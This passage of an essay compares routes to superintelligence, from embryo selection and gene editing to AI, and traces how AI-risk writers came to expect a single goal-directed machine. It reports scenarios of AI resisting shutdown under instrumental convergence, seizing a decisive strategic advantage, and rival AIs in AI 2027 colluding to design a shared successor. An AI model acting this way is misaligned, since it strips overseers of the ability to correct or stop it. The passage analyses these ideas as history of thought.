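Clinics would also lose part of the average gain because the best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern Branwen modeled these losses using data from two groups of IVF patients and the predictors available in 2016, and estimated gains of 0.39 and 0.68 IQ points. The Carmi Lab adds that the scores work considerably worse for people without European ancestry, and that a genetic tendency towards higher IQ is correlated with risks of anorexia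 and autism.

### Several generations in the laboratory

Large gains would require repeated selection. In "iterated embryo selection", scientists would choose the best embryos, take stem cells from them, and turn those cells into sperm and eggs. They would combine these to make new embryos and repeat the process. Shulman and Bostrom thought each round might take six months or less. *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopedia entry, credits Shulman with the first description, in 2009, of the technique in its current form. The philosopher Robert Sparrow called a similar process "in vitro eugenics". According to the abstract in *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*, he thought scientists might also use it to study inherited disorders.

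Shulman and Bostrom estimate that choosing the best of ten embryos would raise IQ by less than 65 points over five rounds and less than 130 over ten. These are upper limits because each round reduces the variation available to the next. Both also assume the same very good predictor as the 11.5-point figure. If gains shrink in proportion under Gusev's 14 percent limit, the upper limits fall to about 35 and 70 points.

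Even 70 points may be too high, because a genetic score becomes less reliable as selection continues. Most of the variants in the score are markers, usually inherited together with nearby DNA that causes the effect. Each new generation reshuffles the DNA and separates some markers from the DNA that matters. Animal breeders can correct for this by measuring new animals and recalculating the weights given to each variant. Scientists breeding ten generations of human embryos in a laboratory would be unable to do the same, because no embryo from the intermediate generations would grow up to take a test.

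The technique is attractive mainly for its speed. Ten rounds in a laboratory would take five years, while ten ordinary human generations take about 250. But the resulting child would then need about 25 years to become a working scientist, so reaching superhuman intelligence this way by 2030, Vinge's upper limit, would have required starting around 2000.

Nobody could have done so, because scientists had no reliable way to make human eggs and sperm from stem cells. The encyclopedia entry calls this the main technical obstacle. Branwen thought the complete technique might take decades, and pointed out that stem-cell research has no steady cost curve from which to forecast a date. Vinge had such a curve for computer hardware. Iterated selection would also need a large pool of donors to avoid inbreeding, or much of the selection would have to go toward removing harmful recessive genes. The children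 would be less closely related to the parents who raised them, which might deter many parents.

Making hundreds of eggs from a woman's stem cells, and selecting only once, would avoid most of these problems. Branwen thought this might add 15 to 30 IQ points, or one to two standard deviations. At Gusev's limit, however, the best of a thousand embryos would gain only about 13 points. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over fifty years, but thought eggs and sperm made from stem cells could allow very large changes.

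### Gene editing and the state of screening

Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly, so parents would not be limited to the variants they carry. In *Embryo Editing*, Branwen notes that failed pregnancies are also less of a setback with editing than with embryo selection. Losing the best embryo may eliminate most of the gain from selection, but every edited embryo can receive the same changes, so the next one is nearly as good.

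Editing embryos for higher intelligence is difficult because so many genes affect it. If each correct edit adds 0.2 IQ points, a gain of 15 points takes 75 edits. At a 1 percent risk of serious damage per edit, an embryo has only a 47 percent chance of avoiding such damage across all 75. The editor must also change the variants that cause differences in intelligence. A polygenic score can use a genetic marker without anyone knowing which causal variant it tracks, but editing that marker may do nothing.

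Branwen says that later work has made his analysis obsolete, particularly *Heritable polygenic editing* (2025) by the geneticist Peter Visscher and colleagues. They modeled editing variants linked to common diseases and calculated that a fairly small number of edits could in theory greatly reduce a person's risk. They predicted that editing many variants in human embryos would become feasible within about three decades. Reducing disease is easier than raising intelligence because a few variants have large effects on some diseases, such as Alzheimer's.

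Embryo screening is already in limited use. Branwen dates the first birth after selection with polygenic scores to mid-2020. A review, *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, reports that IVF patients in some countries can buy such screening, and that the practice is hotly debated. Another review, *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, says that fertility clinics do not offer it as standard care and that professional societies have warned it is not ready. It lists educational attainment among the traits that patients can screen for. Some parents can thus select for something close to intelligence, though the likely benefit is a few IQ points at most.

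### Why evolution has not already done it

Most ways of improving the brain face the same objection. If a simple change would make people more intelligent, and intelligence helped their ancestors survive, natural selection should have made the change already. Yudkowsky called this "Algernon's law" in his teens. The name alludes to Daniel Keyes's story "Flowers for Algernon", in which an operation temporarily makes a mouse and then a man brilliant.

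Yudkowsky returned to the point in 2009, arguing that each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are, so a change to one can upset the rest. For example, enlarging the frontal cortex could do harm, even though people already have a larger one than chimpanzees. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon had hypothesized that an oversized frontal cortex might explain some symptoms of Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that makes people unusually sociable and usually causes intellectual disability.

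In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Bostrom and Anders Sandberg turned the objection into a practical test: ask of any enhancement why people have not already evolved to have it. They described several kinds of good answer. If nobody has one, the enhancement probably has a hidden drawback.

The drawbacks of a larger brain may matter less now than they did during human evolution. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, which was a serious burden when food was scarce but matters little when food is plentiful. A baby's head had to fit through its mother's pelvis, but surgeons can now deliver babies by caesarean section. People may also want traits that evolution did not favor. Selection favors traits that lead to more surviving descendants, so a change that made someone a brilliant mathematician with one child would tend to disappear, even if the mathematician was glad to have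 it. Finally, evolution may have been unable to reach some improvements, because it works by small steps that must not do harm along the way and has had little time to adapt people to modern life.

These replies defeat the objection as a general rule, but they still have to fit the particular change. For a drug that raises the level of acetylcholine, a chemical involved in memory, they have to explain why the brain doesn't already produce more of it. The reason might be that extra acetylcholine uses energy, or that it would make people remember too much that is useless.

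The objection is weak against modest embryo selection, which picks among children the parents could have had anyway. There is also a good answer to it for rare harmful mutations, which everyone carries because selection removes them slowly while new ones appear in every generation. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discussed a form of genetic "spell-checking" that would remove them. The objection is stronger against ten rounds of selection, because the resulting genomes would contain combinations that no living person has had.

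### Benson-Tilsen's survey

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher who now promotes work on human intelligence amplification, wrote the broadest recent survey of these methods, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). He set a goal of many people with intelligence seven standard deviations above average, which by his figures is about one person in a trillion. Only a little over 100 billion people have ever been born, so such a person would probably be more intelligent than anyone in history. Vinge gave no threshold for the biological route, and this goal provides one, although no intelligence test can measure anyone at that level. Benson-Tilsen's main reason for wanting such people is the danger from AI. Writing as tsvibt (2025), he invites counterarguments to this view in *HIA and X-risk part 1*.

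He compared the methods in a table that he openly described as full of "made-up numbers". His written assessments are more useful:

| Method | How it would work | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation | Scan a brain, run a model of it on a computer and improve the software | Scientists know little about slow processes in neurons, and partial success could produce a dangerous AI |
| Editing adult brains | Insert favorable variants into brain cells | Delivery is hard, editing damages DNA, and much of the brain's development is over |
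| Germline engineering | Grow a baby from a cell with many favorable variants | Scientists cannot reliably give the cell the right epigenetic state, and the baby must grow up |
| Signaling molecules | Reactivate states such as a child's ability to learn | Side effects are unknown, and some connections may be lost for good |
| Neural transplants | Add more than 100 million laboratory-grown neurons | Surgery is risky, and the new cells may not connect usefully |

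The epigenetic state is the set of chemical marks that control which genes are active. An embryo with excellent DNA but the wrong marks may not develop into a healthy child. Benson-Tilsen considers getting these marks right the main bottleneck for germline engineering, the method he expects to work. He dismisses ordinary drugs, brain training and the usual brain-computer interfaces as too weak, but has more hope for implants that link brain tissue to other brain tissue.

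He illustrates germline engineering with a calculation. Some polygenic scores explain more than 12 percent of the variance in IQ, so their correlation with IQ is at least a third. If scientists could raise the score by ten standard deviations, IQ would rise by more than 3.3 standard deviations, or about 50 points. He thinks a method that selects repeatedly during the formation of egg and sperm cells might do this for roughly $100,000 in a few months, once someone has developed it.

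A gain of 50 points would give a child of average parents an IQ of about 150, but it is less than half of Benson-Tilsen's goal of seven standard deviations. To reach the full goal at the same rate, scientists would have to raise the polygenic score by 21 standard deviations. Nobody has tested whether the relationship between score and intelligence holds that far outside the normal range. The 12 percent figure also measures the score's accuracy across the population, and Gusev's work suggests that the score would be less accurate within families. Benson-Tilsen's estimate therefore supports a program to produce many very gifted people better than it supports one to produce superhuman ones.

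In *FAQ*, a follow-up on weaker methods, the central difficulty is finding any good reason to believe that a method raises general intelligence at all. Genetic methods have an advantage here because researchers can study existing differences among millions of people, but these methods are slow to improve. *SFF's HSEE grant round*, a later funding proposal, favors genetic methods but concedes that they can benefit only future children and are harder to refine by trial and error than engineering methods. In the comments on Tsvi's survey, a researcher who had spent several years on this approach before moving to AI safety wrote that there was not nearly enough time left for even one generation.

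### Pearce's biointelligence explosion

The philosopher David Pearce made the strongest case that biology could produce its own intelligence explosion. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), he conceded that changing embryos would be too slow, because gains passed from parents to children would build up over hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, which he called "not a BioSingularity". He expected the explosion to come from adults who edit their own genes.

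In Pearce's account, these "biohackers" would start by editing single genes and move on to hundreds. They would add neurons, and perhaps reshape their skulls to make room for larger brains. Each improvement would make them better at finding the next, so progress would be almost unnoticeable at first and then accelerate. Genetic changes would also accumulate, unlike the effects of drugs, which wear off. Only a small elite would need to understand the genetic code, because everyone else could use well-designed editing software. Specialized AI would help model each change before anyone tried it. Pearce therefore thought that people would drive the intelligence explosion and computers would assist them. He also argued that a full superintelligence would have to be conscious, and that digital computers are not conscious.

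Editing adults' genes avoids the biggest weakness of embryo selection, the twenty-year wait for a child to grow up. It also makes the biological route resemble Good's intelligence explosion. A participant in SRG 4 replaced the machine in Good's argument with an "ultraintelligent person" and asked whether the argument still worked. Another replied that such a person may lack the resources to create a greater intelligence, just as an ultraintelligent wasp might surpass every other wasp and still be unable to build a simple computer.

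Pearce's own example shows how difficult the first steps would be. The neuroscientist Joe Tsien and his colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning. The "Doogie mice" learned better but also seemed more sensitive to pain. Pearce suggested a person who copied the change might add another edit to reduce pain. That edit could have its own side effects, and he admitted the number of possible combinations would grow very quickly.

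Someone would have to find the combinations that work. Pearce argued that proper trials would take decades and might be impossible, because everyone except an identical twin is genetically unique. He treated this as a reason for people to experiment on themselves. But if people are too different for trials to be informative, one biohacker's success is also a poor guide for the next. Each person would have to learn mostly from experiments on their own brain, and a bad edit might damage the judgment they need to notice it.

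The cycle would also be slow. Benson-Tilsen thinks editing adult brains could add at most two or three standard deviations, because many relevant genes are no longer active and the best periods for learning have passed. A commenter on his survey suggested that raising average IQ by two standard deviations might be enough to start an intelligence explosion, since more people would then work on further enhancement. The reply was that even an adult who suddenly became that much more intelligent would need perhaps ten years to master a new field. At that rate, five rounds of enhancement would take fifty years.

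Pearce's best answer is that computers would test the edits first, so a few hours of simulation could replace years of experience. But to predict whether an edit improves reasoning, the computer would need a model of the brain detailed enough to reason. Such a model would be close to a brain emulation, which programmers could improve without making any of the changes in a living person.

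## How the awakened computer became a single agent

Most AI risk writing concerns one machine that pursues a goal and overpowers everyone else. Vinge's description of his first route includes no such machine. Later authors made three changes: they concentrated on AI and gave the other routes much less space, they came to expect one dominant AI instead of possibly many, and they replaced Vinge's mind that wakes up with an agent that has a goal. The changes are easy to confuse because the same few people made all three, but each could have happened without the others.

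### One computer or many

Vinge wrote of "computers that are 'awake'", in the plural, whereas he described networks waking up as a single "entity". The plural alone is weak evidence that he expected more than one awake computer to matter, because "computers" can simply refer to a type of machine.

Some of Vinge's examples suggest a single machine, while others involve several. The researchers who adjust a few parameters seem to be watching one model in one laboratory, and the prisoner in the house is alone. But in his argument about built-in rules, people build several versions of the machine, and competition favors the dangerous ones. He also imagines "larger sentients" after the Singularity, with human-equivalent minds working inside them.

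Vinge also thought a strongly superhuman intelligence would probably be a "Society of Mind" with some very competent components. The phrase comes from a 1985 book by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who argued that a mind consists of many small processes, none of them intelligent by itself. Such a mind can still act as a single agent, as people do. Vinge suggested that future ethics might distinguish self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them. Under that rule, whether two computers counted as one mind or two would depend on how fast they could share what they knew. He expected such minds to merge and divide as their problems required, so their number might change often.

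Vinge left open how many awakened computers there would be, and he did not describe any goal that one would pursue. In his account, the danger comes from such a computer's superior ability and from the possibility that people would matter to it about as much as animals matter to people.

### Seed AI

In a comment he wrote as a teenager for Hanson's 1998 discussion of the essay, Yudkowsky divided the Singularity into two stages. "Transhumans," minds that surpass ordinary people in at least one area, speed up history in the first stage, which might last a generation. They then write a seed AI, usually in under a year. The seed can be much less intelligent than a person, as long as it can improve its own design. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next, and Yudkowsky thought the whole second stage might take a fraction of a second.

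Enhanced people were therefore important to his account. He thought that they, or specialists produced by brain surgery, might be able to write a seed AI if ordinary programmers could not. He also saw the first stage as the most dangerous, because he expected wars fought with nanotechnology, which builds things atom by atom. Going straight to AI would avoid those wars. He admitted that he did not know whether superintelligences improve the species that create them or take those species apart for their atoms, but he still thought the Singularity was good. His later work gives AI almost the opposite role.

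That September, Hanson complained on the Extropians list that this analysis rested on assumptions too unusual to represent Vinge's. In a message headed *Re: Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1998) answered that he was discussing a real event that Vinge had noticed, not invented. He conceded that his description of seed AI and the conclusions he drew from it would be "totally irrelevant" if the Singularity came through "neurological enhancement". Similarly, later arguments that depend on a program rewriting itself at high speed may be right about AI but of very little use for understanding a network of people or a generation of gifted children.

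By 2001 Yudkowsky was writing almost entirely about AI. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly book-length work for the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky (2001) asked how to design a superintelligent machine that would benefit people. His default scenario was "a singular 'seed' AI" that improves itself until it is superintelligent and then develops nanotechnology as fast as physical processes allow. The first such machine would potentially have nearly absolute physical power over the world.

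He gave two reasons for working with this scenario, the first of which was caution. A cautious forecaster of a toll bridge's income assumes half the expected traffic, he wrote, but a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Similarly, a designer of AI should prepare for the fastest takeoff and the most powerful machine. An AI that stayed friendly when armed with nanotechnology could probably also run a city's traffic safely, but one that ran traffic safely might be disastrous with nanotechnology. The second reason was the number of lives at stake. A traffic controller would affect a few million people, while the powerful AI would affect everyone alive, about six billion people in 2001. On a simple count, a 0.1 percent chance of the powerful AI therefore matters as much as the certainty of the traffic controller.

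A scenario can be worth preparing for out of caution without being likely. Yudkowsky understood this, and his second reason was that he thought an extremely fast takeoff was the most likely outcome. Caution would also support studying the other routes, since even a small chance of a hostile group mind would deserve attention if it could do as much harm as a hostile machine.

### From many AIs to one

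Yudkowsky forecast a single AI, but under his rule of caution, designers should not rely on that assumption. In a table of assumptions, he listed a "monolithic, singleton AI" among those that make the designer's task easier. A cautious designer should instead assume many AIs with different goals, perhaps evolving in competition, where one hostile AI among millions could do severe damage.

Yudkowsky also argued that a single AI might be the better outcome. If every superintelligent AI governed its own territory, most would be good, but a few might torture their inhabitants behind unbreakable defenses, and eventually one would attack its neighbors. He compared this to turning over playing cards until the ace of spades appears. If each new AI has a 1 percent chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one is 63 percent among 100 AIs and 95 percent among 300. His solution was a "Sysop",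 one friendly AI that acts as an operating system for the solar system and makes it physically impossible to harm anyone without their consent.

The card argument depends on how good the first AI is. If it is the only AI and turns out to be an aggressor, nothing will be strong enough to resist it. If there are many AIs, the others might restrain an aggressor, provided defense is strong enough, but Yudkowsky conceded that either attack or defense could prove stronger. The argument therefore appeals mainly to someone who is confident of getting the first AI right. Yudkowsky thought a friendly AI should decide from the evidence whether a Sysop would help, rather than have programmers build in a preference for one.

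In the 1998 discussion, Bostrom also said he suspected there might not be several independent, competing agents after the Singularity. In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), he defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A dominant AI, a dictatorship or a democratic world government would qualify. Bostrom's singleton can therefore contain billions of people and no AI, while Yudkowsky's 2001 term "singleton AI" means one AI instead of a population of them. Under Bostrom's definition, any of Vinge's routes could lead to a singleton. For example, the nationalistic group mind that Vinge feared would become one if it took over its own country and then the rest of the world.

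Others doubted that anyone could get so far ahead. In the 1998 discussion, Anders Sandberg pointed out that the United States had built nuclear weapons first and still could not control their development worldwide. He argued that the owner of a new technology could dominate everyone only if it was far enough ahead to stop every rival, could detect them all, and was willing to act even if desperate groups struck back.

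### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this at length on a shared blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for one AI's sudden rise. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes a definition in which a foom takes weeks or hours and produces something far smarter than anything else around, able to make decades of technical progress in a short time.

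Hanson first imagined UberTool, a company that uses its tools to build better tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Engelbart's project to augment human intellect. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team broke up. Hanson thought the team had most of the key ideas but lacked the thousands of small insights that usually come from a large community of people who build and use tools. He asked why a small team of AIs, or a single AI, should do better.

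Yudkowsky's answer was that Engelbart's improvements did not help enough in making further improvements. In Hanson's summary of his position, an AI can change its basic mental architecture and people cannot. This argument applies to Vinge's routes as well as to the number of AIs. It explains why an interface like Engelbart's might never lead to runaway improvement, since its users still have the same brains. It does not rule out Pearce's biological explosion, in which adults edit their own genes, because they would be changing their architecture too, although much more slowly.

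Hanson found the speed hardest to accept. Yudkowsky expected an AI to go from much less intelligent than people to much more intelligent in under a week, far out of line with earlier growth rates. The number of dominant AIs depends heavily on how long this takeoff lasts. If the leading project is six months ahead and takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes before the second project's takeoff begins. If takeoff lasts ten years, the second project goes through each stage six months after the first and can buy, copy or steal much of what it lacks. Hanson thought leaked information, shared standards and trade in components would keep competitors close together. They would spread apart if the design depended on a few crucial choices or if early wins made later ones easier.

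Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether it was reasonable to aim for one dominant AI. According to *Seq Rerun Singletons Rule OK*, Yudkowsky argued that people could create a singleton that did nothing nasty, and that it might be better than a world where many agents relied on constant defense and deterrence. Hanson replied that if AIs could not easily take over, a project that announced such a plan might provoke serious conflict. He approved of Yudkowsky's work on the problem but worried that people who overestimated this scenario would neglect other important ones.

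The debate gave little space to most of Vinge's routes. Three chapter titles in the collection mention brain emulations, which Hanson considered the main alternative, and two mention Engelbart. None mentions genes, implants or networks. By the time Hanson and Yudkowsky met for a live debate in 2011, they were arguing mostly about whether "a very small nucleus" would control all the resources or a large part of society would take part.

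In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson described the usual scenario as one in which a single AI system and a small supporting team start with resources that are tiny by world standards. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes the passage and calls Hanson one of the idea's best-informed critics.

### From a waking mind to an agent with a goal

In 1998 Yudkowsky thought giving an AI arbitrary goals was a "hideously bad idea". He expected minds more intelligent than people to work out what was truly good and act on it. He also left open whether the world after the Singularity would contain "more than one abstractable agent".

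Three years later Yudkowsky wrote that "any real-world AI will employ goal-oriented cognition". His simplest example was a thermostat that keeps a room near 73 degrees by turning on the heat at 72 and the air conditioning at 74. A mind does something similar using a model of the world as it is and as it should be. It predicts the results of the available actions and chooses the one that leads to the desired result. Yudkowsky contrasted this with an AI that always picks the first option in alphabetical order. Its actions would cancel one another out, and it would soon break down if it could rewrite itself.

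This shows that a useful AI must act coherently, but an agent can be far more coherent than the alphabetical machine without steering the whole world towards a single end. People, for example, make plans and carry them out, but their aims conflict and change over a lifetime. A program could also pursue each task it receives and then stop. Yudkowsky needed a further argument to show that a self-improving AI would end up with one lasting goal.

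Bostrom made goals central to *Superintelligence* with two claims. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might have no goal except making paper clips. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that machines with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and surviving. The paper clip machine would resist being switched off because it could then make no more paper clips. In 1998 Bostrom had found it hard to see why anyone would build a machine that wanted only park benches, but in 2014 he worried that people might build something like it by mistake.

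With this change, the argument no longer depended on whether the machine was "awake", so it did not require a theory of consciousness, which Vinge never supplied. The danger came from the machine's goals and its ability to plan. But the new argument fits the other routes less well. An enhanced scientist has human motives, and a network of millions of people has millions of aims, some of which conflict. Groups sometimes pursue one goal very effectively, as an army does in wartime, but their members can refuse orders or leave.

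### The structure of *Superintelligence*

Before Bostrom's book, the Singularity Institute's main academic overview was *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who both worked there. They argued that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI would quite possibly follow, and that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value. All three claims are about AI. Muehlhauser and Salamon did not compare the routes, but readers could, because the same collection included Pearce's case for a biological explosion.

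Bostrom compared them himself. *Superintelligence* lists five paths:

1. Artificial intelligence
2. Whole brain emulation
3. Improved biological cognition
4. Brain-computer interfaces
5. Networks and organizations

The last three correspond closely to Vinge's fourth, third and second routes and take up about 15 of the book's roughly 260 pages. Bostrom thought each could raise human ability somewhat but expected machines to go much further.

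About 125 pages then deal mainly with one superintelligent machine. Bostrom asks whether a single project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", large enough for complete world domination. He discusses what a superintelligence could do with that advantage, what it would want, how people might control it, and how they might give it acceptable values. He examines how fast takeoff might be and how far ahead the leading project might get, rather than simply assuming that there will be only one superintelligence. But a world with several gets just one chapter of about 25 pages.

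The agents in that chapter are mostly digital too. Bostrom imagines emulated workers so cheap to copy that competition drives their wages down to the cost of running them. He ends the chapter by asking whether a singleton would form anyway, through a later technical breakthrough, large groups of copies with a common purpose, or a treaty.

One of Bostrom's arguments makes the choice of route seem less important. He distinguished superintelligences that think faster, that combine many minds, and that think qualitatively better. According to *Superintelligence 5*, from an online reading group on his book, he held that each form could eventually create the others, so in the long run all three could do the same things. For example, an intelligent network might build a superintelligent machine. If so, someone interested in the final outcome can reasonably study the machine. But the route still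 determines who is in charge when the machine is built and how much they understand, and both may affect whether it goes well. According to the group's notes, superintelligences might also differ in other ways, including whether they are goal-directed.

### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation, which means running a computer model of a scanned brain, was not one of Vinge's four routes. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, emulation requires a good enough scanner, a way to turn the scans into a model, and a computer powerful enough to run it. Vinge knew of the idea in 1993, since he cited *Mind Children* (1988), in which Moravec described moving a person's mind into a computer. In 1998 Bostrom suggested that if AI software proved very hard to write, the first weakly superhuman minds might be emulations. Vinge expressed doubts about emulation in his 2012 talk.

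An emulation is a program made by copying a person's brain. Its makers would need to copy the brain accurately, but they would not need to understand thought in general. They could then speed the emulation up, duplicate it and edit it like other software. Adding emulation to the list of routes shifted the list towards machines, since two of Bostrom's five paths now ended in a computer. It did not shift the list towards a single machine, because anyone who can run one emulation can run thousands with enough hardware, and Hanson expected an economy full of them.

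### Many copies of one agent

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They say that engineers grow modern AI through training instead of designing it piece by piece, and that training gives it wants that nobody chose. Their central story follows an AI called Sable, which runs many copies of itself, all pursuing the same goals.

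*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, also begins with many AIs. At one point 300,000 copies of an AI called Agent-4 do research at about fifty times human speed. In the ending where the arms race continues, the leading American and Chinese AIs agree to replace themselves with a single successor that they design together.

In both works, a single agent means a single set of goals, however many computers it runs on. Muehlhauser and Salamon had already pointed out in 2012 that copies with the same goals, which they called a "copy clan", would avoid many of the coordination problems that people face. Such a clan is closer to Vinge's society of competent parts than the usual image of a lone machine suggests. This depends on the copies keeping the same goals. If they learned different things or received different instructions, their goals might diverge, and they would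 be more like the networks of separate agents that Tomašev and colleagues described.

The table compares the routes each work names with those it examines as dangers.

| Author | Year | Routes named | Routes analyzed as dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 | Awakened computers, networks, interfaces, biology | Mainly computers; networks and interfaces briefly |
| Yudkowsky | 1998 | Enhanced people, then seed AI | Mainly the period of enhanced people |
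| Yudkowsky | 2001 | Mainly AI | AI |
| Hanson and Yudkowsky | 2008 | AI and emulation, with Engelbart's tools as a comparison | AI and emulation |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon | 2012 | AI and emulation | AI |
| Bostrom | 2014 | AI, emulation, biology, interfaces, networks | Mainly AI; emulation in part |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 2025 | AI, with enhanced people as possible helpers | AI |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | 2025 | AI | AI |

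Bostrom's 2014 list of routes was longer than Vinge's, so the lists did not shrink steadily. The analysis of danger did narrow, in Yudkowsky's case between 1998 and 2001. These authors mostly accepted the move to goal-directed agents, which came at about the same time. They disagreed more about whether to expect a single AI. Hanson accepted that machines would probably transform the world but expected many of them, so someone can agree with Yudkowsky about the route without expecting a single agent.

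## The argument that machine intelligence would come first

Vinge thought that amplifying people was probably an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building AI. Between 2008 and 2014 Yudkowsky, Chalmers and Bostrom each compared AI with human enhancement and favored AI. They argued that engineers can improve software much faster than anyone can improve people, that machines have more room to improve than brains do, and that enhanced people would probably go on to build AI anyway.

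Only the point about speed bears directly on whether machine intelligence or human enhancement would come first. A machine with a higher limit on its intelligence can eventually become more intelligent, but that does not mean it will overtake people sooner. And if enhanced people build AI, enhancement will have come first.

### Speed

A programmer can change a program, test it and copy the better version to thousands of computers within a day. A change to an embryo's genes takes about twenty years to show its full effect on adult reasoning, and every child has to learn everything from the beginning. If a company trains an improved model every four months and a generation of enhanced researchers takes 25 years, the company gets 75 rounds of improvement for each human generation.

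Yudkowsky gave an extreme version of the argument in a 1996 article, which Chalmers (2010) quotes in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. Yudkowsky assumed that computer speed doubles with every two years of work. Once AIs as able as people do that work, the first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to four, so speed would become infinite after four years. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics would prevent this.

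Factories would slow the runaway much earlier. If making and testing chips takes up one of the original two years, and faster thinking does not shorten that year, no doubling can take less than a year. Speed would then grow exponentially but would not run away. Software needs no factory, but AI researchers need chips to test new ideas, so a chip shortage can hold them back too.

The speed argument is strongest against biological enhancement and surgical implants. It is much weaker against networks and ordinary interfaces, because these are largely software, which engineers can also revise quickly.

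Even when AI is compared with biological enhancement, the argument depends on how far away AI is, because fast revision is an advantage only once engineers have a program worth revising. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, although he gave it better than even odds before 2100. A child born in 2015 would be 25 in 2040 and 85 in 2100, so as many as three generations of enhanced people could grow up before the first human-level machine.

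### Ceilings

Brains have physical limits that computers lack. Yudkowsky (2008) pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* that the fastest neurons fire about a thousand times a second, and the fastest nerve fibers carry signals at about 150 meters a second, half a millionth of the speed of light. He concluded that physics would allow a brain that thought a million times faster than a human one. Bostrom later added that a brain must fit inside a skull, while a computer can fill a warehouse.

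Machines are also easier to redesign. Programmers can change any part of a program, run the new version next to the old one, and delete the new version if it is worse. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky called the central question "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI can work on getting more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms, each of which lets it do more work. People can improve their tools this way, but they can hardly improve their own brains.

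Chalmers made a similar distinction. He called a method of producing intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent results. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible, because parents who get better at conceiving do not have cleverer children, though he thought genetic engineering might change that. Brain emulation is not extendible either, since a more accurate copy of a brain is only more like the original. Machine learning is extendible, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

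Vinge expected some feedback from enhanced brains, because an enhanced person might discover further enhancements that nobody else could find. But slow cells and the brain's architecture would hold such people back as long as they kept a biological core, so he thought enhancement would probably be "at best a first stage" in an intelligence explosion.

Chalmers's definitions slightly favor machines. He uses "AI+" for artificial intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human, and he counts people with brain implants, or with good enough external aids, as artificial. If Vinge's third route produced a superhuman user, Chalmers would count that user as AI+. His conclusion that AI+ will probably arrive therefore leaves open whether the first example would be a separate machine or an amplified person.

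The ceiling argument also depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He describes a way the thesis could fail, in which a 10 percent gain leads to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The total gain would never exceed about 21 percent, however many generations followed.

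The writer and software engineer Ramez Naam raised another objection in 2010, recounted in Magnus Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines*. He argued that people already use their latest technology to build the next generation of it, so machines that improve machines are less of a break with the past than they seem. This is a good reason to doubt a sudden explosion, but machines would still have a higher ceiling than brains, because even with gradual progress a machine could use more hardware than any brain contains.

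### Convergence

Several authors argued that every route eventually leads to AI. Chalmers wrote in a 2010 paper, excerpted as *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014), that people who wanted to match the speed and capacity of machines would probably have to give up their biological core entirely, perhaps by replacing the brain piece by piece or by scanning it into a computer and improving the copy. Bostrom wrote that different paths to superintelligence need not lead to different destinations, because more intelligent people and better organizations would also speed up AI research.

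The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* argues that AI, not biotechnology, will determine the long-term future of the galaxy, because AI is the "brains of the operation". The essay adds that other technologies might still come first and deserve higher priority.

This argument assumes that enhanced people would want to build AI. Chalmers qualifies each of his premises with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create others. Unwillingness is one such defeater, and he allows that people or their successors might decide against a singularity and prevent the research. Enhanced people might understand the dangers better than anyone before them and choose to wait. If Vinge is right about competition, they could not wait for long, because a rival would go ahead, but very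 capable people might also be better at making an agreement that held.

Convergence also leaves open how long enhanced people would take to build a superhuman machine. If they did it within a year, the time before the machine would hardly matter, but in fifty years they might settle most of the important questions first.

### Yudkowsky's comparison in 2008

The order mattered to Yudkowsky because he thought the first superhuman intelligence would affect everything after it. He did not believe humanity could continue indefinitely without some mind exceeding the current human limit, so he expected people to face a first challenge. If they met it, they could call on superhuman help with later ones.

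He then imagined someone who was nervous about AI and preferred to scan people into computers, neuron by neuron, and slowly upgrade them to superintelligence. He asked whether this was possible before asking whether it was desirable, so that nobody would become attached to an option that did not exist.

He gave four reasons to expect that someone would build AI before this plan could succeed:

- A simulation has to reproduce every accident of biology that affects thought, so it needs far more computing power than the brain itself provides.
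- Before scanners could capture a whole brain, they would have produced detailed pictures of neural circuits for years, and researchers would have learned from them.
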